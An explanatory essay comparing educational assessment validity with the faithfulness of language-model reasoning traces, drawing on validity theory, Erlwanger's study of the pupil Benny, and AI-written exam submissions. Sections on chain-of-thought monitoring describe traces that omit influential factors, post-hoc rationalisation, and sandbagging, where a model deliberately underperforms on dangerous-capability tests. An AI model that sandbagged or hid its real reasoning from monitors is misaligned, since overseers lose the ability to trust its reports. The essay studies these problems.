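# When written reasoning stops being evidence of the reasoning behind it: educational assessment and model chain-of-thought

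## Two kinds of written reasoning and what people infer from them

Written reasoning is text that sets out how a person or machine reached a conclusion. Schools have long asked for it. A mathematics teacher wants the working as well as the answer, and a history teacher may want the drafts as well as the essay. The step-by-step text that an AI language model writes before it answers is a newer kind, common since about 2022. People read both kinds for much the same purpose, to learn about a process they cannot watch.

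Suppose a teacher is marking an essay on why the Weimar Republic fell. The essay is good, and the student has handed in two earlier drafts with it. The first draft blames only the hyperinflation of 1923. In the margin of the second, the student asks why the collapse came ten years later. The final version gives the inflation one paragraph and spends the rest on the Depression and coalition politics. The teacher concludes that the student noticed a problem with the dates, thought again, and now understands the subject.

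An engineer who maintains an online shop is in a similar position. Some customers have paid twice, so she gives the code to a language model. Before proposing a fix, the model writes a page of text saying that two servers might be handling the same order, that a lock rules this out, and that the retry after a timeout sends a second charge without checking for the first. The fix works, and she concludes that the model found the fault by elimination. Google advises developers who build on its Gemini models to read in a similar way. When a response disappoints them, they should study a summary of the model's "thoughts" to see how it "broke down the task and arrived at its conclusion". *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes it as now common for one language model to review another's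 actions, its step-by-step text, or both.

Neither the teacher nor the engineer has seen the reasoning process itself. *Knowing What Students Know* (2001), a standard American work on educational testing from the National Research Council, says that assessments offer no "direct pipeline into a student's mind". A teacher has to infer what a student knows from what the student does, and an engineer has to infer a model's reasoning from its text in the same way. Here, "record" means any text that people read as a sign of the thinking that produced it, such as an essay, a draft history, shown working, or a model's step-by-step text.

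### How a language model writes a trace

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To write a reply, a computer runs the function on the user's prompt, picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the function again on the longer text. Each run is called a forward pass, so a reply of five hundred tokens takes five hundred forward passes. Each token is part of the input to every later pass.

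*Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), gives the example of a model counting the pamphlets in boxes of several sizes. Suppose 14 boxes hold 24 pamphlets each and 9 boxes hold 36 each. The model may write 14 × 24 = 336, then 9 × 36 = 324, and then add the two to get 660. By the time it reaches the addition, 336 and 324 are part of its input, just as if the user had typed them. Researchers call this intermediate text a chain-of-thought, or a reasoning trace. An experimenter can stop the model halfway, change 336 to 346, and restart it. Amii notes that the model cannot then distinguish the altered trace from its own.

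Models write their steps down because of the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. In each forward pass, the text, represented as long lists of numbers, goes through a fixed stack of layers from first to last. The numbers that the layers compute are the model's activations. A layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but not what higher layers computed. A late result can get back to the bottom of the stack only if the model writes it down as a token, so the text serves as working memory. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by some forty researchers from AI companies, universities and institutes, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the text at some point.

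Much of the model's computation therefore need not pass through the text. The trace about the pamphlets contains the product 336 but doesn't show how the model multiplied 14 by 24. The multiplication happened in activations, during the pass or few passes that produced those digits. Any computation that fits within the depth of the model's layers can happen this way, and unwritten results can persist for a while because activations from one pass also feed the higher layers of later ones. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives an example from rhymed verse, where candidate rhyme words are active inside the model before it writes the line that leads up to them.

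A trace can therefore be necessary for an answer and still omit something that shaped it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, give the example of a model that has to diagnose a patient from laboratory values in unfamiliar units. The model may need the trace to convert the units, since that takes several steps, while the patient's age enters the diagnosis within a single pass and never appears in the text. The researchers do not think a trace should contain everything, because that would mean transcribing the whole forward pass, but a reader can reasonably ask for an abstraction that includes the key factors.

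Text can also carry information that people cannot read, because nothing in the architecture stops a model from using ordinary words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues expect current models to use words mostly as people do, because the models learned language from human writing, but they present this as a tendency from training and not as a guarantee.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long trace before answering. The practice began in 2022 as a prompting technique. Users got better answers to simple logic and mathematics problems when they supplied worked examples or told a model to think step by step. OpenAI's o1, in 2024, was the first model trained to do this, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. The training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever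 led to a rewarded result. In the basic form, the reward depends only on the final answer, so training changes the trace only insofar as it helps produce good answers. The same model writes both the trace and the answer. When Anthropic introduced "extended thinking mode" with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, it described the mode as the same model giving itself more time. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, gives the length of traces as anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

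Researchers disagree about whether this text should be called reasoning. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that he thinks of it as closer to mumbling to jog one's memory. He hypothesizes that the tokens make a good answer more likely to come next, and that their meaning to a human reader is incidental. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI holds that "the model is reasoning like a human would". The mechanism is compatible with either view. Training on answers rewards text that helps, whether it helps by stating the next step of an argument or by shifting the probabilities in a way no reader would guess.

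### Raw trace, summary and later explanation

Product interfaces and news reports use the phrase "the model's reasoning" for several different texts. One is the raw trace, which the model writes before its answer and uses as input when generating that answer. Most customers never see it. OpenAI has withheld raw traces since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. Developers can still read their own models' traces, and anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can read that model's traces.

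Customers get a summary instead of the raw trace, if they get anything. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's current guide for developers, explains that a different model writes the summary and that the model doing the thinking never receives it, so the summary cannot have contributed to the answer. On the newest Claude models, even the summary stays hidden unless the developer asks for it. Because customers can't read the raw trace, they can't resolve even small discrepancies between a summary and an answer. In a sample that OpenAI prints, someone has asked for the capital of France. The summary mentions a plan to add a hint of the city's charm, but the answer is a single sentence naming Paris. The model may have dropped the plan later in the raw trace, or the summariser may have added a detail that wasn't there.

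People close to the technology blur the distinction too. In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry. "We have released the chain of thought," Bubeck told Quanta Magazine. But OpenAI had released a "rewritten summary" of it, which two human experts prepared with help from another OpenAI model.

An explanation on request is written after the model has answered, when the user asks how it got there. The answer is now part of the model's input, but the reasoning trace may not be. In the conversation OpenAI uses to illustrate its system, for example, questions and answers carry over from one step to the next while the reasoning tokens are dropped. The explanation relates to the trace roughly as a student's reflective commentary, written a week after the essay, relates to the drafts. The commentary may be accurate, but it played no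 part in producing the essay.

### What a reader may conclude

The National Research Council begins its account of assessment with the question "Evidence about what?" Essays and answer sheets are only data until someone says which conjecture they bear on. Validity, the assessment specialists' term for how well a record supports a conclusion, therefore depends on which conclusion the reader has in mind.

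A reader of a good essay or a clean trace may conclude that the answer is right, that the author could do as well on similar problems, or that the author reached the answer in the way the text describes. These are usually all true together, so they feel like a single conclusion, but one can easily be true when another is false. A pupil who copies the right answer to a multiplication problem from her neighbour may have no idea how to multiply. A strong pupil can use a sound method and still get the answer wrong by slipping on the last line. Another may see the answer at once, then write out the long method because the teacher gives marks for it. Her answer is right and she could solve similar problems, but the working on the page is not how she got there.

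Each conclusion needs a different check. Anyone can test an answer without reading the reasoning, as when the engineer runs her payment system or mathematicians examine the proof. The natural way to test ability is to set a new problem. The route to an answer is harder to check, because many different routes could produce the same right answer, or even a run of right answers.

The claim about the route, which is the main subject of what follows, matters more for some purposes than others. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that scientists already rely on AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, without knowing what associations it uses. If every output can be reliably checked, the outputs may be enough. But Mitchell also wants "the right answer for the right reason", because there is little reason to trust a method that is right for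 the wrong reasons in cases nobody has checked. Teachers also need to know about the route. To help a student who gets probability questions wrong, a teacher has to know whether the student is, for example, confusing conditional with compound probability, which a mark out of ten does not show.

In AI safety, how a model reached its answer can be the only concern. Bürger and colleagues give the example of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test of dangerous capabilities. The wrong answers do no harm in themselves, and a weaker model might give the same ones honestly. The testers would worry about the sandbagging model's reason for giving them.

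That case also shows that a claim about the route has two parts. Bürger and colleagues distinguish questions of process, about which steps the model took or which topics it worked through, from questions of influence, about what made it answer as it did. They treat questions of outcome, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task, separately from both. A record can describe the process accurately without showing what influenced the answer. Every step in the engineer's page of text may have taken place, but a code comment identifying the retry as the cause may have determined the answer before the elimination began. AI researchers call a trace faithful to the extent that it accurately represents what produced the answer.

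### Substitution and rationalisation

A record can fail to show the thinking behind an answer in two ways. In substitution, the record comes from something other than the thinking it is meant to show. For example, a boy's older sister does his long division and he copies out every line. The working is correct, but it records her calculation rather than his. In rationalisation, the author sincerely or automatically gives a plausible but false account of how the answer came about. For example, a man buys a car because he fell for it on the forecourt, then tells his friends that he chose it for the fuel economy, and believes it. Unlike the boy, he made the decision and came up with the explanation himself.

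The two failures undermine different conclusions. In substitution, the supposed author did not produce the record, so the teacher loses her grounds for thinking that the boy worked the problem and that he is able. The car buyer gives a wrong account of his choice, but he may still be an excellent judge of cars, and the choice may be a good one. The remedies also differ. Watching the boy do his homework would expose the substitution, but watching the buyer choose the car would not expose his mistake, because he would make the choice himself and sincerely give the same reasons.

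A model may settle on an answer in its activations before it writes any of the trace, and the trace then supplies an argument for that answer. AI researchers call this form of the second failure post-hoc rationalisation. The term applies even if the process is automatic and the model neither believes anything nor intends to mislead. Copying from a sister has no direct counterpart in a raw trace, because the same model writes both the trace and the answer. The summaries are a closer parallel, because a different model writes them.

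Some cases are borderline. Anthropic compares a model that has received a hint to a student who gets a note before an exam saying that the answer is A. The student picks A and writes plausible reasons in the space for working, without mentioning the note. If she knows that the note decided her answer, she has worked backwards from it, and what she wrote is a substitute for the reasoning the examiner wanted to see. If she has persuaded herself that she would have picked A anyway, she is rationalising. The examiner may read exactly the same words in both cases.

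## Validity: when a record supports a claim about thinking

If a student who knowingly worked backwards and one who has fooled herself write the same words, an examiner cannot tell them apart by reading more closely. She needs to know how words like these usually come about. Specialists in educational and psychological testing have argued about this question of validity since at least the 1920s.

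The usual authority on test validity is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American associations publish jointly: AERA (educational researchers), APA (psychologists) and NCME (specialists in educational measurement). The 2014 edition, the latest in English, defines validity as "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for particular proposed uses. The associations call it incorrect to speak of "the validity of the test" without further qualification, though people often describe a test as simply valid or invalid.

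They give the example of a school district that tests children for kindergarten readiness and turns away those with low scores. If the scores predict how well children cope with kindergarten tasks, the district can defend its reading of the scores as a forecast. If it also claims that the screening does children the most good, it needs different evidence, because the children with low scores may be the ones who would gain most from going. Michael Kane, a validity theorist at the American testing organisation Educational Testing Service (ETS), argues more generally in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) that evidence for an interpretation does not by itself justify a use built on it, and that a bad use does not necessarily discredit the interpretation.

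Samuel Messick, also of ETS, did much to shape the modern definition. In *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990), he described validity as "a matter of degree, not all or none", and said that new findings can strengthen or weaken it. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he applied the same principles to portfolios, work samples and any other way of documenting consistent behaviour, and to attributes of institutions and objects as well as people. The definition therefore covers a draft history or a model's trace as well as an examination.

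### Benny's decimals

In the early 1970s S. H. Erlwanger, a researcher at the University of Illinois, was visiting a sixth-grade class to help pupils who had fallen behind in mathematics. Benny, a twelve-year-old in the class, did not seem to be one of them. The class used Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI), in which pupils worked alone through an ordered series of worksheets and tests. They had to score at least 80% to pass each skill. Benny had used IPI since second grade and was in a small group that had completed more units than the rest of the class. His teacher thought he was one of her best mathematics pupils.

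Erlwanger (1973), in *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics*, describes asking him to write 2/10 as a decimal. Benny wrote 1.2.

To convert a fraction to a decimal, Benny added the numerator and denominator, then put a decimal point somewhere in the sum. For 2/10 he got 12 and wrote 1.2, for 5/10 he got 15 and wrote 1.5, and for 429/100 he got 529 and wrote 5.29. The correct answers are 0.2, 0.5 and 4.29. Each of his answers was too large by exactly one, because adding 10 tenths or 100 hundredths adds one whole. When the denominator wasn't a power of ten, the error varied. Benny gave 1.5 for both 4/11, which is about 0.36, and 11/4, which is 2.75. He knew that his rule gave different fractions the same answer, and it didn't bother him.

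Benny applied his methods consistently, could explain them, and did not change them under pressure, so Erlwanger rejected the idea that he had forgotten earlier work and was guessing.

The marking could miss all this because a teacher's aide only compared the answers with a key and returned the paper straight to Benny. The teacher saw his working only if he chose to discuss it with her. When he fell short of 80%, he looked for the pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to fit. The worksheets also let pupils get answers right without understanding them. One set of exercises began with a completed example, which turned 6 24/100 into 6.24. A pupil could do the next by putting the digits in the same places, without adding anything or knowing what a hundredth was. Erlwanger watched Benny trace over the dotted numerals in the printed models and then work rapidly through the rest.

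Some of Benny's rules also gave correct answers. To multiply decimals, he multiplied the digits as whole numbers and then counted the decimal places, so he correctly got .35 for .7 × .5 and could have scored full marks on a page of multiplication. But he counted the places the same way when he added, so he got .07 for .3 + .4.

Benny learned little even from having his answers marked wrong. He knew that 1/2 and 2/4 are the same number, and that he would lose the mark if he wrote one where the key had the other. So he concluded that his other rejected answers were probably right as well, in a form the key did not list. He told Erlwanger that finding the expected answer was "like a wild goose chase".

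Benny's was the first of six case studies that made up Erlwanger's dissertation, according to Leatham (2014). A single case cannot show how many IPI pupils were like him, and Erlwanger asked for research on pupils of other backgrounds and abilities. But Benny's case does show that a pupil could get passing marks for years without knowing what a decimal is.

### What the tests missed and what they let in

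A construct is the knowledge, skill or process that an assessment is meant to measure. Messick identified two main threats to the validity of a conclusion about a construct, and Benny's tests had both.

A test may leave out an important part of what it is meant to measure, which Messick called construct underrepresentation. Understanding decimals includes knowing that 2/10 and 0.2 are the same quantity and that this quantity is less than one. Benny could pass without knowing either. Asking him to mark 2/10 on a number line might have quickly exposed the problem.

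Alternatively, something outside the construct may raise or lower the score, which Messick called construct-irrelevant variance. When the outside influence helps, he called it "construct-irrelevant easiness", and gave the example of a sight-reading test in which the musician already knows the piece. Benny got the same kind of help from the printed models and from his practice at fitting answers to a key. Outside influences can also make a test too hard, as when a science test is written in prose so difficult that weak readers cannot show the science they know. Benny had a small version of this problem whenever he lost the mark for writing 2/4 instead of 1/2.

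What counts as irrelevant depends on what the tester set out to measure, and Messick warned that people will disagree about it. Skill in explaining mathematics might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of "mathematical power", a broader goal that American mathematics teachers had adopted. IPI's designers had defined each objective as something a pupil should be able to do. If the objective was to complete exercises of a certain form, spotting the pattern was a legitimate way to meet it, and Benny had mastered more than most of his classmates. But his teacher took the marks to show that he understood the earlier work adequately, a conclusion the tests could not support.

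### The links between a mark and a conclusion

Kane's method makes such gaps easier to find. The tester writes down every step from the pupil's work to the final conclusion and decision, then looks for evidence for each one. In Benny's case, the first step, called scoring, goes from his written answers to a score. The second, generalisation, goes from that score to how he would do on similar questions. The third, extrapolation, goes from there to what he understands about decimals outside the test. The school then moves him to the next unit based on that conclusion.

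Each step has its own assumptions, and good evidence for one step does not support the others. Even if the aide compared every answer with the key perfectly, the argument failed at generalisation, because Benny wrote 1.2 when someone gave him a fraction without a model beside it. Newton's presentation on validity theory, *The importance of ideas*, follows Kane in requiring a sound argument to be coherent and complete, and all of its inferences and assumptions to be plausible.

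Completeness is the hardest of these to check, because people easily overlook an assumption they share. Messick found an example in Kane's own work, which listed seven assumptions behind a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. None of them concerned the use of a single total score, which lets strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others. Whether a placement test should allow this is open to question.

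One remedy is to look for ways the argument could fail. Woodworth, Kharbach and Doe (2026), in *Validity Architecture for AI Integrated Assessment (VAAI)*, recommend asking of any task whether a student could meet the standard without having the competence. They had coursework and generative AI in mind, but asking this about IPI would have revealed the same problem, since a pupil could meet its standard by adjusting answers to the key. They also acknowledge the criticism that Kane's approach can become circular, because it relies on professional judgement about what evidence is enough, and the people making that judgement may be those who already believe in the test.

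When a conclusion concerns how somebody reached an answer, AERA, APA and NCME ask for evidence about response processes, meaning what test-takers do to arrive at a response. If a test is supposed to measure mathematical reasoning, for instance, its developers should find out whether people reason about the problems or apply a standard procedure that happens to fit them. The associations suggest asking test-takers about their strategies and recording eye movements or response times. For writing, they suggest keeping successive drafts or an electronic log of revisions. They apply the same scrutiny to markers, who might respond to neat handwriting when they are supposed to judge content.

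The associations ask for evidence of process only when a tester makes a claim about process. A tester who wants to know only whether people can solve a problem does not need to know how they solve it.

Padilla and Benítez (2014), in *Validity evidence based on response processes*, observe that interest in how people arrive at their answers may be as old as the idea of validity. Yet Zumbo, Maddox and Care report that assessment researchers have no consensus on what response-process data are. A keystroke log, for example, records typing, and using it as evidence of thinking requires a further argument, which can fail.

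Erlwanger's interviews are unusually good response-process evidence because the rule Benny stated also predicted what he would write for one fraction after another. An invented explanation would have been unlikely to do that. Benny's word alone would have been weaker evidence, because people can sincerely misdescribe their own thinking, which researchers have to allow for in think-aloud studies.

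The follow-up shows that correct answers can support only a narrow conclusion. Erlwanger gave Benny remedial lessons twice a week for eight weeks, 45 minutes at a time, and interviewed him again five weeks later. Benny now correctly wrote 29/10 as 2.9 and 8/100 as .08, but he still gave .07 as the answer to .3 + .4. He gave .7 for 3/10 + 4/10, and thought both answers were right because one sum used decimals and the other did not. A test of conversions alone would have suggested that the lessons had worked.

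### Validity as a causal fact

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) offers a prominent alternative to the definition in the *Standards*. It holds that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. A thermometer meets this condition because temperature is real and a rise in temperature makes the mercury rise. On this account, validity is a property of the test itself, and the question about IPI is whether differences in pupils' understanding caused the differences in their marks. Benny's marks evidently had other causes, but that does not prove that understanding had no effect on the marks of the rest of the class.

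The case for the causal account begins by distinguishing what validity is from how people find out about it. In a 2003 paper, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh complained that theorists had focused on how to know that a test is valid, how to investigate its validity and how to use the scores, and had neglected what it means for a test to be valid. They argued that calling an interpretation valid only repeats that it is true. In *Whose consensus is it anyway?*, Borsboom later described the two sides as using the word "validity" for two different claims. One is the factual claim that a test measures what it is supposed to measure, and the other is the evaluative claim that somebody's interpretation of a score is justifiable.

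The difference matters when new evidence appears about an unchanged test. Suppose researchers publish a careful study supporting a reading test that schools have used for years. If validity is the degree of support for an interpretation, it rose on the day of publication, although the test and the children stayed the same. Borsboom and his colleagues can say instead that the test was measuring reading all along and people now have better reason to believe it, which seems a more natural description.

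The main difficulty with the causal account is that it requires the attribute to exist. Temperature exists, but "readiness for kindergarten" may be a bundle of habits and skills that adults group together because schools need them, with no single thing in the child that causes the score. If so, the account, strictly applied, would leave the district without a valid measure, even if the scores predicted well how children got on. Kane has objected that in many testing situations, including most high-stakes ones, talk of truth "seems hollow". Defenders of the causal account reply that causes may be hard to establish, but this is no reason to leave them out of the definition.

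Lorrie Shepard has considered another case that favours tying validity to use. Suppose applicants to American medical schools begin dropping humanities courses for science because science raises their admission test scores. The test may then stop identifying the people who will do best at medical school, although its questions have not changed. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends the definition that joins interpretation and use, and by that definition the test has become less valid for selecting students. A supporter of the causal account could say that the test measures scientific knowledge as well as before, but that scientific knowledge has become a poorer guide to success. The two descriptions are compatible. The dispute is over what "validity" should mean, and Bandalos (2018), in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*, notes that no definition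 satisfies everyone in the debate.

For essays and reasoning traces, the broader definition is more convenient, because readers draw several conclusions from the same text and have to defend each one separately. But the disagreement narrows when the conclusion is about how the writer or model reached an answer. "She worked it out from the dates" is a causal claim, so anyone who builds a Kane-style argument for it has to include a premise about what caused the answer and support it with more than the quality of the prose.

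### How far a good essay should move a teacher

Neither account tells a teacher how much to conclude from a single essay. Borsboom's two conditions either hold or fail, and Kane's method ends in a judgement about a whole argument. Designers of assessments do sometimes need numbers. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI as a Design Variable*, describe the "evidence model" that designers build for this purpose, which specifies how patterns in a student's work raise or lower the estimated likelihood that the student has some piece of knowledge. The simplest version of the calculation uses a likelihood ratio:

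likelihood ratio = probability of the record if the claim is true ÷ probability of the record if the claim is false

The reader multiplies the odds they gave the claim before seeing the record by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the record is no evidence for or against the claim.

The numbers in this example are invented. A teacher has 200 students, of whom 100 understand why the Weimar Republic fell and 100 do not. Before reading their essays, she would put the chance that a given student understands at 50%, or odds of 1:1. Suppose 80% of the students who understand write a good essay, as do 10% of those who don't. She will receive 90 good essays, 80 from the first group and 10 from the second, so about 89% of the good essays come from students who understand. The likelihood ratio is 80% ÷ 10%, or 8, so a good essay raises the odds that its writer understands from 1:1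 to 8:1.

Now suppose good essays become easier to produce without understanding, perhaps because students have generative AI, and the share of students without understanding who write them rises from 10% to 70%. The teacher receives 80 good essays from students who understand and 70 from students who do not. A good essay now comes from a student who understands about 53% of the time, and the likelihood ratio has dropped to about 1.14. An essay identical to one she read the year before would be just as good, but it would now give her almost no evidence about whether its author understands.

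The value of the essay declines by degrees between these two cases:

| Good essays among students who do not understand | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the author of a good essay understands |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 89% |
| 20% | 4 | 80% |
| 40% | 2 | 67% |
| 60% | 1.3 | 57% |
| 70% | 1.1 | 53% |
| 80% | 1 | 50% |

The likelihood ratio halves when the share of good essays among students who do not understand rises from 10% to 20%, but changes little when that share rises from 70% to 80%. A good essay was strong evidence because students who did not understand rarely wrote one, so even a small early increase weakens it considerably. At 20%, a teacher who took a good essay as a sign of understanding would still be right four times out of five. Disregarding the essay at that point would be as much of a mistake as still trusting it at 70%.

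Poor essays also become weaker evidence. In the original class, poor essays come from 20 students who understand and 90 who don't, so a student who hands one in has an 18% chance of understanding. After the change, the numbers are 20 and 30, and the chance is 40%. The teacher is less able to find the students who need help.

She might not notice any of this. Suppose that nine students in ten understand the subject, perhaps because the course is selective. Under the original conditions, a good essay would raise her confidence that its author understands the subject from 90% to about 99%. Under the new conditions, it would raise it only to about 91%. She will be right about most of her students in either case and may credit the essays, even though nearly all of her confidence now comes from what she already knew about the class.

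Knowing how a student worked can restore an essay's value as evidence of understanding. The 70% is an average over different students. Suppose that three-quarters of those who do not understand have capable help and produce a good essay 90% of the time, while the rest work alone and do so 10% of the time, which gives 70% overall. If the teacher learns that a particular student worked alone, and if students who understand still succeed 80% of the time without help, the ratio for that student's essay goes back to 8, even though the text is the same.

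The ratio also depends on the claim. Benny's passing mark was good evidence that he would pass the next IPI test, since he had passed so many in the same way. It was much weaker evidence that he knew what a decimal was, because a pupil who didn't know would also pass with Benny's rules and his skill at fitting answers to the key. Similarly, in the engineer's double-payments case, if the model was about as likely to write the same page after a code comment had revealed the fault, the page is almost no evidence that the model found the fault by elimination, however well the fix works.

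Evidence in this sense does not require the causal link that Borsboom and his colleagues demand. If diligent pupils tend both to understand the lesson and to keep neat notes, neat notes are some evidence of understanding, even though understanding did not make them neat. But if the school began to require neat notes from everyone, a teacher could no longer use them to judge who understood. Evidence that rests on a causal link is less easily lost this way, but it can still be weak. In the invented class, understanding may still cause the difference between 70% and 80%, so the essay could meet the causal definition of validity and yet barely change the teacher's mind.

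A teacher whose essays have lost their value as evidence may ask for drafts as well. If a convincing set of drafts also had a likelihood ratio of 8, she could multiply 8 by 8 to get odds of 64 to 1 only if the drafts added evidence that the essay had not already provided. To check this, she has to compare students who have all handed in a good essay, and ask how much more often those who understand the material can also show convincing drafts than those who don't. If whoever or whatever wrote the essay can write the drafts just as easily, the ratio for the drafts is close to 1, and they barely change the odds.

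## Student essays, drafts and writing logs produced without understanding

Long before AI, students could hand in good essays on subjects they did not understand. A parent could rewrite the weak paragraphs, a friend could pass on last year's coursework, or a stranger could write the whole essay for a fee. Researchers use the term "contract cheating" for getting someone else to do the work, and "essay mills" for firms that sell essays.

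According to *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs* (Crossley, Holmes and colleagues, 2024), universities could detect plain copying with programs such as Turnitin, which compared each essay with the internet and with large collections of other students' work and found matching strings of words quite reliably. These programs could not detect an essay that someone else had written to order, because its text matched no existing source.

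Most estimates of how many students buy essays come from surveys of students. Philip Newton's 2018 review, *How Common Is Commercial Contract Cheating in Higher Education and Is It Increasing?*, covered 65 studies dating back to 1978, with 54,514 participants in total. On average, 3.5% of students admitted to paying for work, but in samples from 2014 onwards 15.7% did. Newton thought that most of the surveys probably underestimated the practice because of how researchers recruited participants, and that the rise might reflect a greater willingness to admit to cheating of every kind. The surveys also asked about different things. In a 2019 study of 14,086 students at eight Australian universities, Bretag and colleagues found that about 6% admitted to at least one of several kinds of outsourced cheating, but that total included unpaid help and help in examinations.

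Even by the highest of these figures, students wrote most of the essays they submitted. But to judge a good essay, a teacher would need to know how common bought work was among students who did not understand the subject, and none of these figures measures that.

### Coursework in English schools

England had a similar problem with younger pupils. The GCSE, the examination that most pupils take at 16, included a large share of coursework from its first papers in 1988, and for a few years some English courses had no final examination. Pupils did much of the coursework at home. By the mid-2000s the government and its curriculum authority were worried that parents were helping, that pupils were copying text from the internet and that teachers were giving too much guidance. The government dropped coursework from GCSE mathematics, and from 2009 schools replaced it in most other subjects with "controlled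 assessment", in which pupils wrote up their work in class under a teacher's supervision.

Controlled assessment partly restored the link between the text and the pupil, because a teacher could now vouch for who had written it. Teachers were less able to vouch for the earlier stages, because in many subjects pupils could research and prepare with much less supervision and might still arrive with ideas that somebody else had supplied. The sessions also took up teaching time. After a review in 2013, the regulator, Ofqual, decided that the redesigned GCSEs should rely on examinations except where an examination could not test the skill, as in drama or art. Schools began teaching the redesigned GCSEs in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT was released.

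*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) describes an existing trend towards online examinations that students take at home, which the Covid-19 pandemic sped up in 2020. Universities wanted to test memory less and to include students who could not easily come to campus, and the change also saved money. In 2022 Parliament made it a crime in England to sell essay-mill services to students or to advertise them. Within months, any student with an internet connection could get an original essay for free.

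### The Reading test

Scarfe and his colleagues tested whether their own university, Reading, would notice exam answers written by AI. With the approval of senior staff, they set up special student accounts and submitted answers by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to online examinations in five undergraduate psychology modules covering every year of the degree. Some examinations required four short answers of up to 200 words each within two and a half hours, and others required a 1,500-word essay. The researchers submitted the model's answers unedited, which they regarded as the most detectable way to use it. The AI scripts made up about 5% of the total in each module, and the markers did not know about them.

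Scimex's press notice about the study, *AI-generated exam submissions evade detection at reputable university*, describes an experiment with 33 students' worth of AI-generated answers. Markers did not detect 94% of the AI submissions, which would be 31 of the 33. The AI scripts scored half a grade boundary higher than the students' on average, or about five marks, since most British degree classes are ten marks wide. On a typical module, the AI scripts had an 83.4% chance of outscoring the same number of real scripts picked at random.

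For a teacher trying to infer understanding, the marks matter more than the failure to detect AI use. A student who knew no psychology and pasted the questions into an AI model could expect a slightly better result than one who had studied, so a good script was no longer evidence of knowledge among students willing to do this.

Scarfe and colleagues did not measure how many students were willing to submit AI-written answers. Nobody supervised the students, so some of their scripts may also have come from GPT-4, and the study did not strictly compare AI with unaided people. The experiment was also small and took place in one department. According to *Exams*, an account of the study on the teaching website Teacher Toolkit, the AI had more trouble with the more abstract reasoning in the third-year examinations. That was a limit of GPT-4, which is several generations behind the models students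 can use now.

Software did not reliably catch the AI-written work that markers missed. OpenAI withdrew its detector, which had recognised only 26% of AI-written text. Turnitin first advertised that its detector caught 97% with fewer than one false alarm in a hundred, then acknowledged that results in real use differed from those in its laboratory. Detectors can also flag second-language writers' work more often than native speakers' work. Human readers already struggled with older models. In a study cited by Crossley and colleagues, people recognised text from GPT-2 about 60% of the time and did no better than chance with its successor, GPT-3.

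### Universities in 2026

In the think tank Higher Education Policy Institute's *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, 94% of 1,054 full-time British undergraduates said they used generative AI to help with assessed work. That figure covers students who ask for an explanation of a p-value as well as those who ask for a whole essay, so it doesn't show how many had AI do the work for them.

In the summer of 2026, the Office for Students, which regulates universities in England, asked how they were coping with AI. It worked with Advance HE, a body that supports university teaching, and published the results in November as *Making AI work for students* (2026). The researchers heard from more than 300 people through roundtables, workshops and interviews. McVitty (2026) reports in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI* that 91 students or student representatives and at least 127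 institutions took part.

The report's main finding on assessment is that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised work to a high standard without showing the knowledge or skills the work is supposed to test. It adds that detection tools are unreliable, and that a university usually cannot tell for certain whether a student followed its AI policy. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026), a blog post by one senior official from each organisation, reports that students were frustrated by this too. Some felt pressure to use AI because they saw it as the most reliable way to get a good grade.

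This kind of project can show how widely a concern is shared, and here the concern came from well over a hundred institutions rather than one psychology department. It cannot measure how often students act on the opportunity, because "frequently possible" describes the assessments rather than what students do. The Office for Students concluded that secure assessments, in which students cannot use AI, will often be the most effective. Rust (2026) replied in the trade press, in *Don't throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, that universities can protect the integrity of assessment without scrapping coursework and going back to traditional examinations.

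*Trained to stop learning*, published in March 2026 by the higher-education news and analysis organisation Wonkhe, provides the most detailed evidence on what students think they have learned. Wonkhe surveyed 1,055 students at 52 British institutions and held focus groups with student representatives. Of the students surveyed, 38% admitted that they sometimes hand in work they couldn't explain all of without looking it up again, and 33% agreed that they could get good grades without understanding the material deeply.

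A student who understood an essay in November may well need her notes to explain it in March, so the 38% includes ordinary forgetting. Another 47% worried that their grades did not fully reflect what they knew, but grades can understate knowledge as well as overstate it. Disabled students gave markedly different answers to questions about grades, and their comments suggest that some think assessments understate what they know. Wonkhe also recruited its respondents through students' unions, so they may differ from students in general.

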